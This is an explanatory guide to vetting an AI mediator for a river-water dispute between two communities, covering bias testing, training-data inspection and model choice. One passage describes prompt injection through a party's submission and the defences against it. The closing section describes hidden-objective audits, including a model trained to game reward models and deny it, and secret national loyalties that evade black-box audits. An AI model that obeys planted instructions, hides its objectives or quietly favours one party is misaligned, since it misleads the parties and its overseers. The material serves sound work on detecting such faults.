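The parties, like the operator, can cheat. Under the midpoint rule, Karsa gains half a point for every point it adds to its stated limit. If it claims to need 54 per cent instead of 50, the midpoint rises from 52.5 to 54.5. But if Velm also exaggerates and says it would let Karsa have no more than 51, the limits no longer overlap, and the talks fail even though both communities would have signed a deal.

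Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings to scores partly because people can overstate how much they like or dislike an option. Rankings reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the earlier vote among two people from Karsa and one from Velm, B won, and the orchard owner ranked the statements A, B, C. If the owner had falsely put C second, each statement would have beaten one other by two to one. Drawing lots to break the tie would then have given the owner's favourite, A, a one in three chance of winning, but C, the owner's least favourite, would have had the same chance.

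A party can also try to give the model instructions in its submission instead of stating an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero tested this on data from the British experiments, replacing one participant's opinion with such a text and asking seven models, most of them small and all without special defences, to write the group's statement. The attacks often changed which side the statement took. They worked best when the text read like a reasoned instruction and when opinion was closely divided, as it would be between two opposing communities with equal weight.

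Gudiño-Rosero's defence used a detector to remove suspicious text, converted opinions into a structured form, and trained the model further to follow the majority. The combination greatly reduced successful attacks, though Gudiño-Rosero warns that better detectors may prompt more sophisticated attempts. Karsa and Velm would need to train the model on a different rule, because following the majority of individuals would favour Velm.

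A detector also gives the operator a new way to cheat, because the operator could use it to flag Velm's legitimate submissions as attacks. When the mediator rejects a text, it should tell the party that submitted it and let that party rewrite it. Each community could also approve the structured version of its submission before the model uses it. Real votes limit the damage from attacks the detector misses, since a slanted draft must still win support from both panels.

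### Hiding the parties' names

Hiding the parties' names from the mediator may not stop it from favouring one of them. The operator could replace Karsa and Velm with "Party A" and "Party B", assigning the letters at random, so that the names themselves could not affect the result. But the submissions would still mention orchards, a sluice, a growing town and a 1974 agreement. A model that knows the region could work out who wrote them, and so could any official at the ministry. Removing those details would also remove the facts the mediator needs.

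The councils can measure how much anonymity remains by asking another model to guess which community wrote each submission. If the model is nearly always right, hiding the names adds little protection. Anonymity may still protect individuals within a community, such as a grower who privately favours compromise, because many of their neighbours could have written the same thing.

Hiding people's identities from one another can also do harm. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in Korea, in groups of three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI relayed the junior member's views without revealing whose they were. Junior members participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the senior members discounted the messages as coming from a machine. If a grower's plea for compromise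 reached Velm this way, perhaps nobody there would believe a person had written it.

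## Choosing a model and checking its training data

Real votes and paper ballots limit the harm a slanted model can do, but the parties still have to choose a model to write the drafts. Their choice determines how much they can learn about where any slant came from.

Developers offer three levels of access. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and users can only send it text and read its answers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A fully open model also comes with its training data and the code that turned the data into a model.

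| Type | Example | Maker | What the parties can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, a US company | Answers and whatever the company publishes |
| Open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, a Chinese company | Answers, parameters and internal calculations |
| Open weights | Ergo | Amazon, a US company | The same |
| Fully open | Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public institutions | All of these, plus the data, code and intermediate versions |
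| Fully open | Olmo 3.1 | Ai2, a US non-profit | The same |

### What the parties give up by choosing openness

The strongest models are closed, but their lead over open-weight models is only a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two groups on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, while the open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo scored 337 and 323. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's 177 days earlier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on another of the firm's indexes in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

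These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, so the private figure is probably a better guide to how a model would handle an unfamiliar river dispute.

Open weights also don't guarantee that the parties can run the model themselves. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, it needs about 3,000 gigabytes of memory. Karsa and Velm would have to rent the machines, and then they would have to worry about a cloud company as well as the ministry.

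Fully open models are smaller and weaker. In July, two universities and a supercomputing centre released version 1.5 of Apertus, a fully open model, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026). The larger takes up about 140 gigabytes, and Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* gives instructions for splitting it across four graphics processors. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Apertus 1.5* that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus does not aim to compete with private companies' frontier models. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still limit the model's competitiveness.

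The main American alternative is Olmo. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with their training data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Ai2's *Olmo 3* dates the models to November 2025 and the 3.1 update to December. Ai2 released a newer suite, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026 to help researchers study how models learn. None of its five models would make a good mediator. The largest in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* has only 2.7 billion parameters, and all five are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

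A weaker model may be good enough to draft statements. The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from about 1.4 trillion tokens (words and parts of words). The larger Apertus model also has 70 billion parameters but learned from 17 trillion tokens, so it can probably write statements at least as good as those the British groups endorsed. It may take a stronger model to estimate two communities' private limits, or to ignore instructions that one side has planted in its submission.

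The councils can settle this by testing candidates against their specification, starting with the most open. If Apertus or Olmo passes, a stronger model would add little, and they couldn't examine its training data. If both fail, the councils can move on to open-weight models, and consider a closed model only if those fail too.

### Whether the maker's country matters

Parties to an international dispute may distrust a model because of its maker's country. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China. It used pairs of prompts that described the same violation of international law but swapped the aggressor and the victim. Another model scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15.

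All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested countries. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. Some models refused the task or disputed the scenario for only one of the two countries, which accounted for much of their gap.

The maker's country was a poor predictor of a model's score. For countries in conflict or tension, OpenAI's two models scored 2.87 and 4.53, while the Chinese company MiniMax's scored 4.95. The two OpenAI models therefore differed by 1.66 points, while the worse one differed from MiniMax's by only 0.42. A party that insists on a model from a friendly or neutral country may get a false sense of safety. The study measured how uneven the answers were but did not trace the cause, which could be the pretraining data, the later fine-tuning or both.

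### How a slant gets into training data

The simplest cause of bias is unequal coverage, as when only one community has a newspaper. But two communities with 13,000 people between them may barely appear in any dataset, so the training text about other rivers probably matters more. If most of that text comes from governments defending their existing shares, the model may treat existing use as the natural starting point for a settlement.

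Well-intentioned data rules can also make coverage unequal. Xu and colleagues exclude material with restrictive licences and respect website owners' requests not to be crawled, even when the request came after the crawl. If Karsa's newspaper blocks crawlers and Velm's council website does not, the dataset will lean towards Velm. Such rules may also favour official publications, which governments often release for free, over journalism that readers pay for.

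The words each side uses can imply its position. Karsa's growers might call the 1974 arrangement a "settlement", while people in Velm call it a "quota". A model trained on text that mostly says "settlement" will tend to use that word, which makes changing the arrangement sound like a breach of faith.

The problem is greater when the parties speak different languages. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2024) collects questions about 251 disputed territories in the claimants' 49 languages. It reports that a model's answer about who owns the Spratly Islands may depend on whether the question is in Chinese, Tagalog or Vietnamese. A mediator that spoke privately with each party in that party's language could therefore start each conversation from different facts.

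Governments can also influence a model by publishing propaganda in bulk. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state media in open Chinese-language training datasets, and found that commercial models had memorised its distinctive phrases. Those models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

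That difference might simply reflect how Chinese speakers write about their government. The researchers therefore further trained an open-weight model on state propaganda, and its answers about China's institutions became more positive. This is their strongest evidence, because it shows that the propaganda itself can cause the slant. It does not show how much of the slant in any commercial model comes from propaganda, since the researchers could not see those models' training data.

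A small group of raters can shape a model's fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. A group that small can easily share a preference for legalistic answers. Developers now often have a model rate answers against written criteria instead. For Apertus, Xu and colleagues publish both the criteria and the resulting pairs of answers, so each council can look for a criterion that would favour the other side.

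### Inspecting the data step by step

The inspection begins with an inventory of every dataset, recording its source, version, licence and the training stage that used it. The inventory should also name any model that wrote part of the data. Apertus comes with a public list of its datasets, with their versions and licences. For Olmo 3.1, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* links to three public datasets used to train the base model, the largest labelled as 5.5 trillion tokens.

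The inspectors then count the documents and words from each source and in each language. They should count pretraining and fine-tuning data separately, because a few thousand fine-tuning examples can affect the model's behaviour far more than the same number of web pages.

Next, each council supplies a list of disputed terms, and the inspectors search for all of them. Suppose that "historic water rights" appears in 84,000 documents and "equitable water use" in 21,000. Velm might conclude that the data favours Karsa by four to one, but many documents mention historic rights in order to attack them. One reader from each community should therefore classify a random sample for each term, without seeing where the documents came from. A sample of 400 gives percentages accurate to about five points either way. In this invented example, the readers find:

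| Term | Documents | Favour existing users | Favour a new division | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "historic water rights" | 84,000 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| "equitable water use" | 21,000 | 10% | 70% | 20% |

If no document contains both terms, about 44,100 documents favour existing users and 39,900 favour a new division. The imbalance is much closer to 1.1 to one than to four to one.

The inspectors can also check the mediator's wording against its training data. OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 introduced in 2025, searches Olmo's training data for exact matches to phrases in an answer. If the mediator refers to Karsa's "long-established entitlement", the tool can show which documents contain that phrase. A match does not prove that those documents caused the answer, because the model may have learned the idea elsewhere. Exact matching will also be less useful for Apertus, whose developers trained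 it not to repeat text word for word.

Comparing checkpoints can reveal when a slant appeared. Xu and colleagues publish a separate version of Apertus after each main stage of fine-tuning. If the base model treats Karsa and Velm alike but the next version favours Karsa, the inspectors can focus on the examples used between the two. To test a suspected cause, they can train one copy of the base model with those examples and another without them, then compare their proposals.

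Ai2 reports that independent researchers have used its open releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. These faults are not evidence of partisan bias, but the researchers did not need the developer's permission to find them.

Finally, the developer should make a cryptographic commitment to the dataset so that nobody can replace it unnoticed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and finding a second file with the same code is practically impossible. The developer hashes every document, then repeatedly hashes the resulting codes in pairs until one code remains, and publishes that code. Any later change to the dataset would produce a different final code. In a dataset of a billion documents, anyone can confirm that a particular document is included by checking about 30 codes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

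A commitment shows that the data has not changed since the developer published the code, but not that the developer trained the model on that data. A developer could publish a balanced dataset and train the model on a different one.

### Proving that the data produced the model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addressed this gap by introducing the proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier the data in the order the model saw it, the training code and regular checkpoints. The developer also commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so it cannot later pick choices that fit a false account.

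The verifier can then start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the results. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less computation, which relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just been trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the listed documents, it probably wasn't trained on them. In their experiments, these methods caught a wide range of attacks.

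Repeating all the training would cost about as much as the original run, so verifiers check only part of it. Suppose a developer divides the training into 1,000 segments and cheats in ten. A verifier who repeats 100 randomly chosen segments has about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one of them, at about a tenth of the full cost. If the developer cheated in only one segment, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Repeating segments is therefore more likely to detect a largely false dataset than to detect a small addition meant to favour one side.

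The verifier also has to see the data, which developers of closed models usually won't allow. Zero-knowledge proofs could make this unnecessary, because they let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) review 27 studies published up to August 2025 in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*. In what they call verifiable training, the developer proves that the parameters came from running the declared procedure on the committed data. Checking a proof usually takes much less computation than producing it.

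Such a proof still takes far too long to produce for a large language model. Kaizen, a 2024 system for these proofs, took 15 minutes to prove one training step, using 16 examples, for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. The proof took only 130 milliseconds to check. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of parameters, a step of that size for the larger Apertus model would take about 73 days, and training a language model takes many thousands of much larger steps. The two kinds of model work differently, so this is only a rough estimate.

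Karsa and Velm could more realistically repeat part of a fully open model's fine-tuning than verify its pretraining, which would be beyond either council's budget for a 70-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning uses much less data and is the easier place to add a deliberate slant. Each council could ask a university it trusts to do the work, provided the release includes the exact settings and the internal state of the training software at the chosen checkpoint.

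### Why disclosure is often incomplete

Even if a developer discloses all of its training data, there is too much for people to read. The first version of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At roughly three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 86,000 years to read it nonstop. Random samples reveal common patterns but will miss rare ones. If someone had planted 250 documents among a billion, a sample of 400 would have about one chance in 10,000 of including any of them. Searches work better, but only if the inspectors know which words to look for.

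Most developers also do not publish their training data. Some of it is under copyright, so they may have no right to redistribute it even if they could legally train on it. They treat their selection of data as a trade secret, because revealing it would help competitors. A developer could let inspectors run the councils' searches on its premises and publish only the counts. The councils would then have to trust the inspectors, and trust that the developer had shown the inspectors the real dataset.

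The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Companies must name the large public datasets, describe private ones in general terms, and disclose whether they used their customers' data or text written by other models. They must also list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content taken. The requirement also applies to open models, and the Apertus developers have published the documentation.

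The template is mainly meant for copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data, and it is too coarse for an inspection of bias. It gives the total amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens. Karsa's newspaper, with a century of articles, might be on the list of domains, but Velm could not tell how many of its articles the developer had used. If Velm's small website was not on the list, Velm would not know whether the developer had left it out of the dataset or it fell below the list's cut-off. The summary also contains no documents to search. It can help the councils compile a shortlist, since a model whose summary lists few sources in one side's language deserves suspicion, but they will need the data itself or the developer's cooperation to inspect a model further.

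Having the data would not prove that the model is impartial either, because *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) show that a trait can pass into a model through training data that looks harmless. The inventory should therefore identify every model that wrote or rated training examples, including those used to fine-tune a fully open model. Finding no problems in the data can make an accidental slant less likely, but the councils still have to test how the finished model treats them.

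## Testing the model for bias and hidden loyalty

A party-swap test, which reruns a case with the parties' names exchanged, is the most direct way to see how the finished model treats the two communities. The test is simple to run, but testers can easily mistake random variation for bias, or miss a real bias by running too few cases.

### Running a party-swap test

1. Each council writes half of the invented disputes and keeps them secret until the test, so that nobody can tune the mediator to them. The cases should resemble real submissions and come with the instructions and documents that the mediator will have in the talks.
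2. The testers make a twin of each case by exchanging the communities' names and anything else that identifies them, such as the names of officials and streets. The facts about the upstream and downstream communities stay where they are. Both twins present the submissions in the same order, and the upstream community comes first in half the pairs.
3. The mediator handles each twin from a fresh start, at the settings it will have in the talks. The testers also run some cases twice without exchanging anything, which shows how much the output varies by chance.
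4. Software compares the shares of water that the mediator proposed.
5. To compare the wording, the testers replace the names in both texts with "the upstream community" and "the downstream community", shuffle the texts, and give them to equal numbers of raters from Karsa and Velm. Each rater picks the text that treats the upstream community better, or reports no difference.
6. The testers restore the names and count. If the text that treats the upstream community better is the one in which Karsa was upstream, the pair favours Karsa.

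The test instructions have to match those in the real talks because a few words can change a model's slant. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral.

Hiding the names from the raters protects the test from the hostile media effect. A grower from Karsa who reads two anonymous texts cannot tell which would help Karsa, so cannot favour it even unconsciously. But removing the names may not be enough. When Abboud and colleagues removed only the country names from texts about real conflicts, an AI model still identified both countries in almost half of the pairs. When they also removed capitals, leaders and characteristic places, it identified both in about 10 per cent. The councils can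 check their blinding by asking raters to guess which community was upstream in each text. If the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding worked.

### Deciding whether a difference is due to chance

Suppose the councils test 400 pairs, and a pair counts as different only when most raters from each community choose the same text. In 280 pairs they don't. Of the other 120, 75 favour Karsa and 45 favour Velm. If the names had no effect, each of the 120 would be like the toss of a fair coin. The usual test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

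z = (75 − 45) / √(75 + 45) = 30 / 10.95 = 2.74

A fair mediator would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about six times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.006), so chance is a poor explanation. This formula leaves out the 280 pairs without a difference, but they count when estimating the size of the bias. Karsa came out ahead in 30 more pairs than Velm, or 7.5 per cent of the 400, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 13 per cent.

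Smaller biases take far more testing. Suppose the mediator's true split is 55 to 45, and the councils want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of differing pairs they need is:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

If only 30 per cent of pairs differ, the councils have to test about 2,600. The sample specification has 200 invented disputes, which would yield about 60 differing pairs and roughly a one in eight chance of detecting such a split. A computer can run 2,600 pairs overnight, but at five minutes a pair each rater would need more than 200 hours to read them. The councils should therefore look for small biases in the proposed shares, which software can compare by the thousand, and have the raters read only a sample of the wording.

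The 2,600 pairs also have to come from different disputes. Running 26 disputes 100 times each would mostly show how the mediator handles those 26. Abboud and colleagues had 61 scenarios and thousands of prompts, and calculated their margins of error by resampling the scenarios, because answers to the same scenario are not independent.

An even split can hide two biases that cancel out. A mediator might favour Karsa on water and Velm on money, and 60 pairs would then go each way. Counting each issue separately would reveal this, but the councils have to choose the issues in advance. If they test ten issues at the 5 per cent level, a fair mediator has a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one. Dividing the threshold by ten, to 0.5 per cent, reduces that chance to about 5 per cent.

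### Why "no significant bias" is not enough

Testers may find no significant bias only because they ran too few cases. Suppose the ministry tests 20 pairs and finds that the shares proposed for the upstream community differ by an average of 0.6 percentage points in Karsa's favour, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across pairs. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 1.3 points. Because this includes zero, the ministry can truthfully report no significant bias. But the interval also includes a bias of 1.3 points, more than twice the specification's limit of half a point.

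Now suppose the councils test 200 pairs and find an average difference of 0.2 points, with an interval from about 0 to 0.4. This result isn't significant either, but unlike the ministry's, it is good evidence that the bias is smaller than half a point. An operator who has to prove that the bias is below a limit needs to run more tests, while one who only has to avoid a significant result benefits from running fewer.

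The councils should therefore tighten the symmetry rule in their specification to require the whole confidence interval, not just the average, to lie within half a point of zero. The same reasoning applies to the rule that no more than 5 per cent of pairs may differ by over three points. If ten of 200 pairs exceed the three-point limit, the observed rate is exactly 5 per cent, and the true rate could easily be higher. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 5 per cent, the councils can allow no more than four of the 200 pairs to exceed that limit.

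A mediator can pass every test and still be biased. If it slants 1 per cent of its outputs, the chance of seeing no slanted outputs in 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A clean run of 300 therefore rules out only rates above about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. More generally, n tests without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n. If the mediator writes 500 messages during the talks, a 1 per cent rate would mean about five slanted messages, and one of them might contain the final proposal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in all settings.

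### Poli-Bias and the need for controls

In Poli-Bias, Abboud and colleagues swapped aggressor and victim, which is close to a party-swap test between real opponents. The 61 scenarios cover war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide, aggression and violations of maritime law. In one, a country's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant. The researchers set the scenarios in the future and used neutral place names such as Eastville. They asked the models to classify the act under the law, rate its severity, defend the attacker, or argue for the victim.

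Sixteen of the 32 pairs of countries were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other 16 were controls: eight pairs of real countries without a salient recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight pairs of fictional ones. Each of the seven models answered 800 pairs of prompts, which makes 5,600 in total. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

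- framing, such as "collateral damage" for one country and "civilian casualties" for the other
- severity, or how serious the act sounds
- argument, or how fully the answer makes each side's case
- legal standards, such as citing a specific article for one country and only "international law" for the other
- attribution, such as "forces committed" for one country and "violations occurred" for the other

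The controls are needed because two long answers always differ somewhat. A model's score on the controls shows how inconsistent it is when no live conflict is involved. The gap between that score and its score on live conflicts measures bias better than either score alone.

| Model | Conflict or tension (0–15) | Controls (0–15) | Gap | Refused outright for one country only | Disputed the scenario for one country only |
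|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 18.0% | 22.3% |

All seven gaps are statistically significant. A council that looked only at the first column of scores would prefer Qwen3.5-397B to GPT-OSS-20B, which is inconsistent about everyone, even though Qwen3.5-397B's gap is more than twice as large.

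The researchers also measured inconsistency by rewording the opening sentence of some prompts without exchanging any countries. For scenarios about countries in conflict or tension, this produced an average score of 2.54, compared with 3.78 when they exchanged the countries. About two thirds of the apparent bias was therefore ordinary variation. Karsa and Velm would mistake such variation for bias if they skipped the runs in which nothing changes.

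One-sided objections to the scenario are harder to interpret. Qwen3.5-397B accepted that Saudi Arabia had bombed Yemeni civilians, but when the roles were reversed, it objected that Yemen's forces do not have such bombs. The objection may be accurate, but it casts doubt on only one of the two accusations. Telling the models to accept the stated facts lowered the scores of both Qwen models and MiniMax-M2.7 by 0.43 to 1.08 points. A mediator that knows the region might likewise object that Velm is really downstream. The councils should include the instruction to accept the stated facts when they use the real names, and also test invented rivers with invented names.

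Refusals can also make a model look fairer. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score on conflicts partly because it refused 21 per cent of those prompts outright, usually for both countries. A mediator that refuses to help either community treats them equally but doesn't move the talks forward, so the councils should report refusals separately.

The models differed most in their arguments, but their arguments differed almost as much in the controls. Differences in framing rose most when the countries were in conflict or tension, followed by differences in attribution and severity. Raters in the water dispute should therefore pay particular attention to the mediator's choice of words and whom it blames for the shortage.

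When one side clearly came out ahead, it was Israel rather than Iran 89 per cent of the time, Ukraine rather than Russia 86 per cent, and the United States rather than China 76 per cent. But the fictional Aurelia also came out ahead of the fictional Ferrum 76 per cent of the time, perhaps because its name sounds more pleasant. If the councils invent communities for their tests, they should use many different names.

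Abboud and colleagues also told the models that the user was a law student from one of the two countries. This changed the answers considerably but rarely in a consistent direction. Only Qwen3.5-397B's answers shifted significantly towards the user's country, moving towards it in 21 per cent of pairs and away from it in 9 per cent. A mediator in caucus always knows which side it is talking to, so the testers should ask it the same private questions twice, first posing as Karsa and then as Velm.

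The study is a limited guide to mediation. All its prompts were in English, each conversation was one question and one answer, and the models analysed violations of law instead of proposing compromises. A model could therefore do well on Poli-Bias and still favour one side in a long negotiation.

### How far to trust an AI judge

Abboud and colleagues used an AI judge because people could not easily have read all 5,600 pairs. But a biased judge could make a biased mediator look impartial. They chose Claude partly because no other Anthropic model was in the study, so it never scored a model from its own developer. They then checked the judge in four ways.

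Swapping the order of the two answers changed the judge's total score for 56 per cent of pairs, and the average change across all pairs was 0.83 points. The researchers therefore averaged the scores from both orders. A second judge, GLM-4.7, scored conflict pairs 1.52 to 2.17 points higher, but it ranked the models almost identically, and its scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Hiding the countries from Claude lowered its scores for real conflicts by only 0.20 points more than for fictional countries, so its opinions about particular countries had little effect on the overall scores. They had more effect on which country it named as the winner. With the countries hidden, its preference for Israel over Iran fell from 87 to 64 per cent in the subset tested.

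In the last check, two people scored 50 pairs without seeing the judge's scores. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 between the two people and 0.50 between them and Claude. Half of the pairs were those the AI judges disagreed on most. On the other half, chosen at random, kappa was 0.81 between the two people and 0.69 between them and Claude. An AI judge can therefore rank several candidate mediators, but it is less reliable on a single contested text.

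*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI models as judges of bias in news headlines and Facebook posts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.65 to 0.68. GPT-5 agreed with them at only 0.34 without guidance, but did substantially better when given a definition of each type of bias. The models relied too heavily on how positive or negative the words were, and had trouble telling a writer's own position from a quotation. A mediator's summary has to quote both sides, so an AI judge might mark it as biased against Karsa for accurately reporting Velm's statement that Karsa's growers are greedy.

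The councils can use an AI judge to screen thousands of pairs and give human raters the pairs with the highest scores, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because it shows how often the judge misses something the raters would catch. The judge and the mediator should come from different developers, since two related models could share a slant.

### What the developers' own tests measure

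Anthropic's test also uses pairs of prompts, but the two prompts ask for opposing things, such as the best case for a policy and the best case against it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model grades whether the two answers are comparable in depth and quality. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1 per cent of the prompts, down from 5.1 per cent.

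Even-handedness scores of this kind should come with a count of the uneven pairs that favoured each side. A score of 98.3 per cent leaves about 23 uneven pairs, and it would be the same whether they split 12 to 11 or all favoured one side. The even split would be no cause for concern, but the odds against all 23 favouring the same side by chance are more than four million to one.

The choice of grader matters here too. For an earlier version of the test, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. A mediator could fail Velm in the same way by politely acknowledging its concerns but leaving them out of the draft.

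The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newer 5.5 models scored 99 per cent on the company's even-handedness test in October. The site, which is run by software, found no published number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error for that result. It ran 36 pairs of mirrored prompts on two of the models, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated between 34 and 36 of them as even-handed. A result of 34 out of 36 is consistent with a true rate from about 82 to 98 per cent, so the test is too small to confirm or contradict the company's figure.

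OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) introduced a test that scores individual answers instead of comparing pairs. The test imitates ordinary ChatGPT use and checks for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing political questions without good reason. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found about 30 per cent less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, and signs of political bias in fewer than 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT responses. OpenAI acknowledges that it developed the test mainly for English and for American politics.

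The 0.01 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most ChatGPT conversations are not about politics. If one response in 100 dealt with a political question, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones. Every message in a mediation concerns the dispute, so the councils need the rate among relevant responses.

Neither company's test swaps two named opponents while keeping the facts the same. A high score may help the councils choose which models to test, but it doesn't show how a model would treat Karsa and Velm.

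### Looking for a hidden loyalty

A party-swap test works best on a bias that shows up often, but a hidden loyalty may appear only in rare circumstances. If a model favours Velm in one case in 10,000, then 300 random tests have about a 3 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰) of including at least one such case. The councils would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance, and they would still have to notice the slanted output.

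Searching more cleverly helps, especially with good access to the model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, even when this meant doing things users would not want, and they trained it not to admit this. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it messages and read its answers, failed.

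Only one team worked in the second condition, so the comparison is only suggestive. The hidden objective also affected many ordinary answers. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. A loyalty that appeared only in one river dispute would leave fewer clues. Still, the result is a strong argument for a fully open model, because only that would give Karsa and Velm as much access as the successful teams had.

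Later work has automated the search. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent identified the same model's hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the game to 56 models, each trained not to admit to one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator did best with tools that sent the model many different prompts, and tools for reading the model's internals helped less. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model to hide its behaviour, so an audit that works on test models may fail against an opponent who hides a behaviour more carefully.

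The narrowest loyalties are the hardest to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors testing a model from outside detected nothing when they did not know which party it favoured, and little when they did.

Karsa and Velm have an advantage over most auditors because they know whom to suspect. Only these two communities stand to gain from a slanted mediator in this dispute, so Velm can concentrate on signs that the model favours Karsa, and Karsa can do the reverse. They also know that a hidden loyalty would harm them only if it affected the talks. Testing should therefore concentrate on close copies of the real talks, with the real names, documents and instructions.

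The councils can also replay the actual talks. After each proposal, a council with its own copy of the model can swap the two communities' names throughout the record and generate the proposal again, perhaps 50 times with each set of names. The testers don't have to guess what might trigger a hidden loyalty, because the record contains any circumstances that triggered it in the real session. If the average share for the upstream community drops by two points when its name changes from Karsa to Velm, Velm has specific grounds for a complaint.

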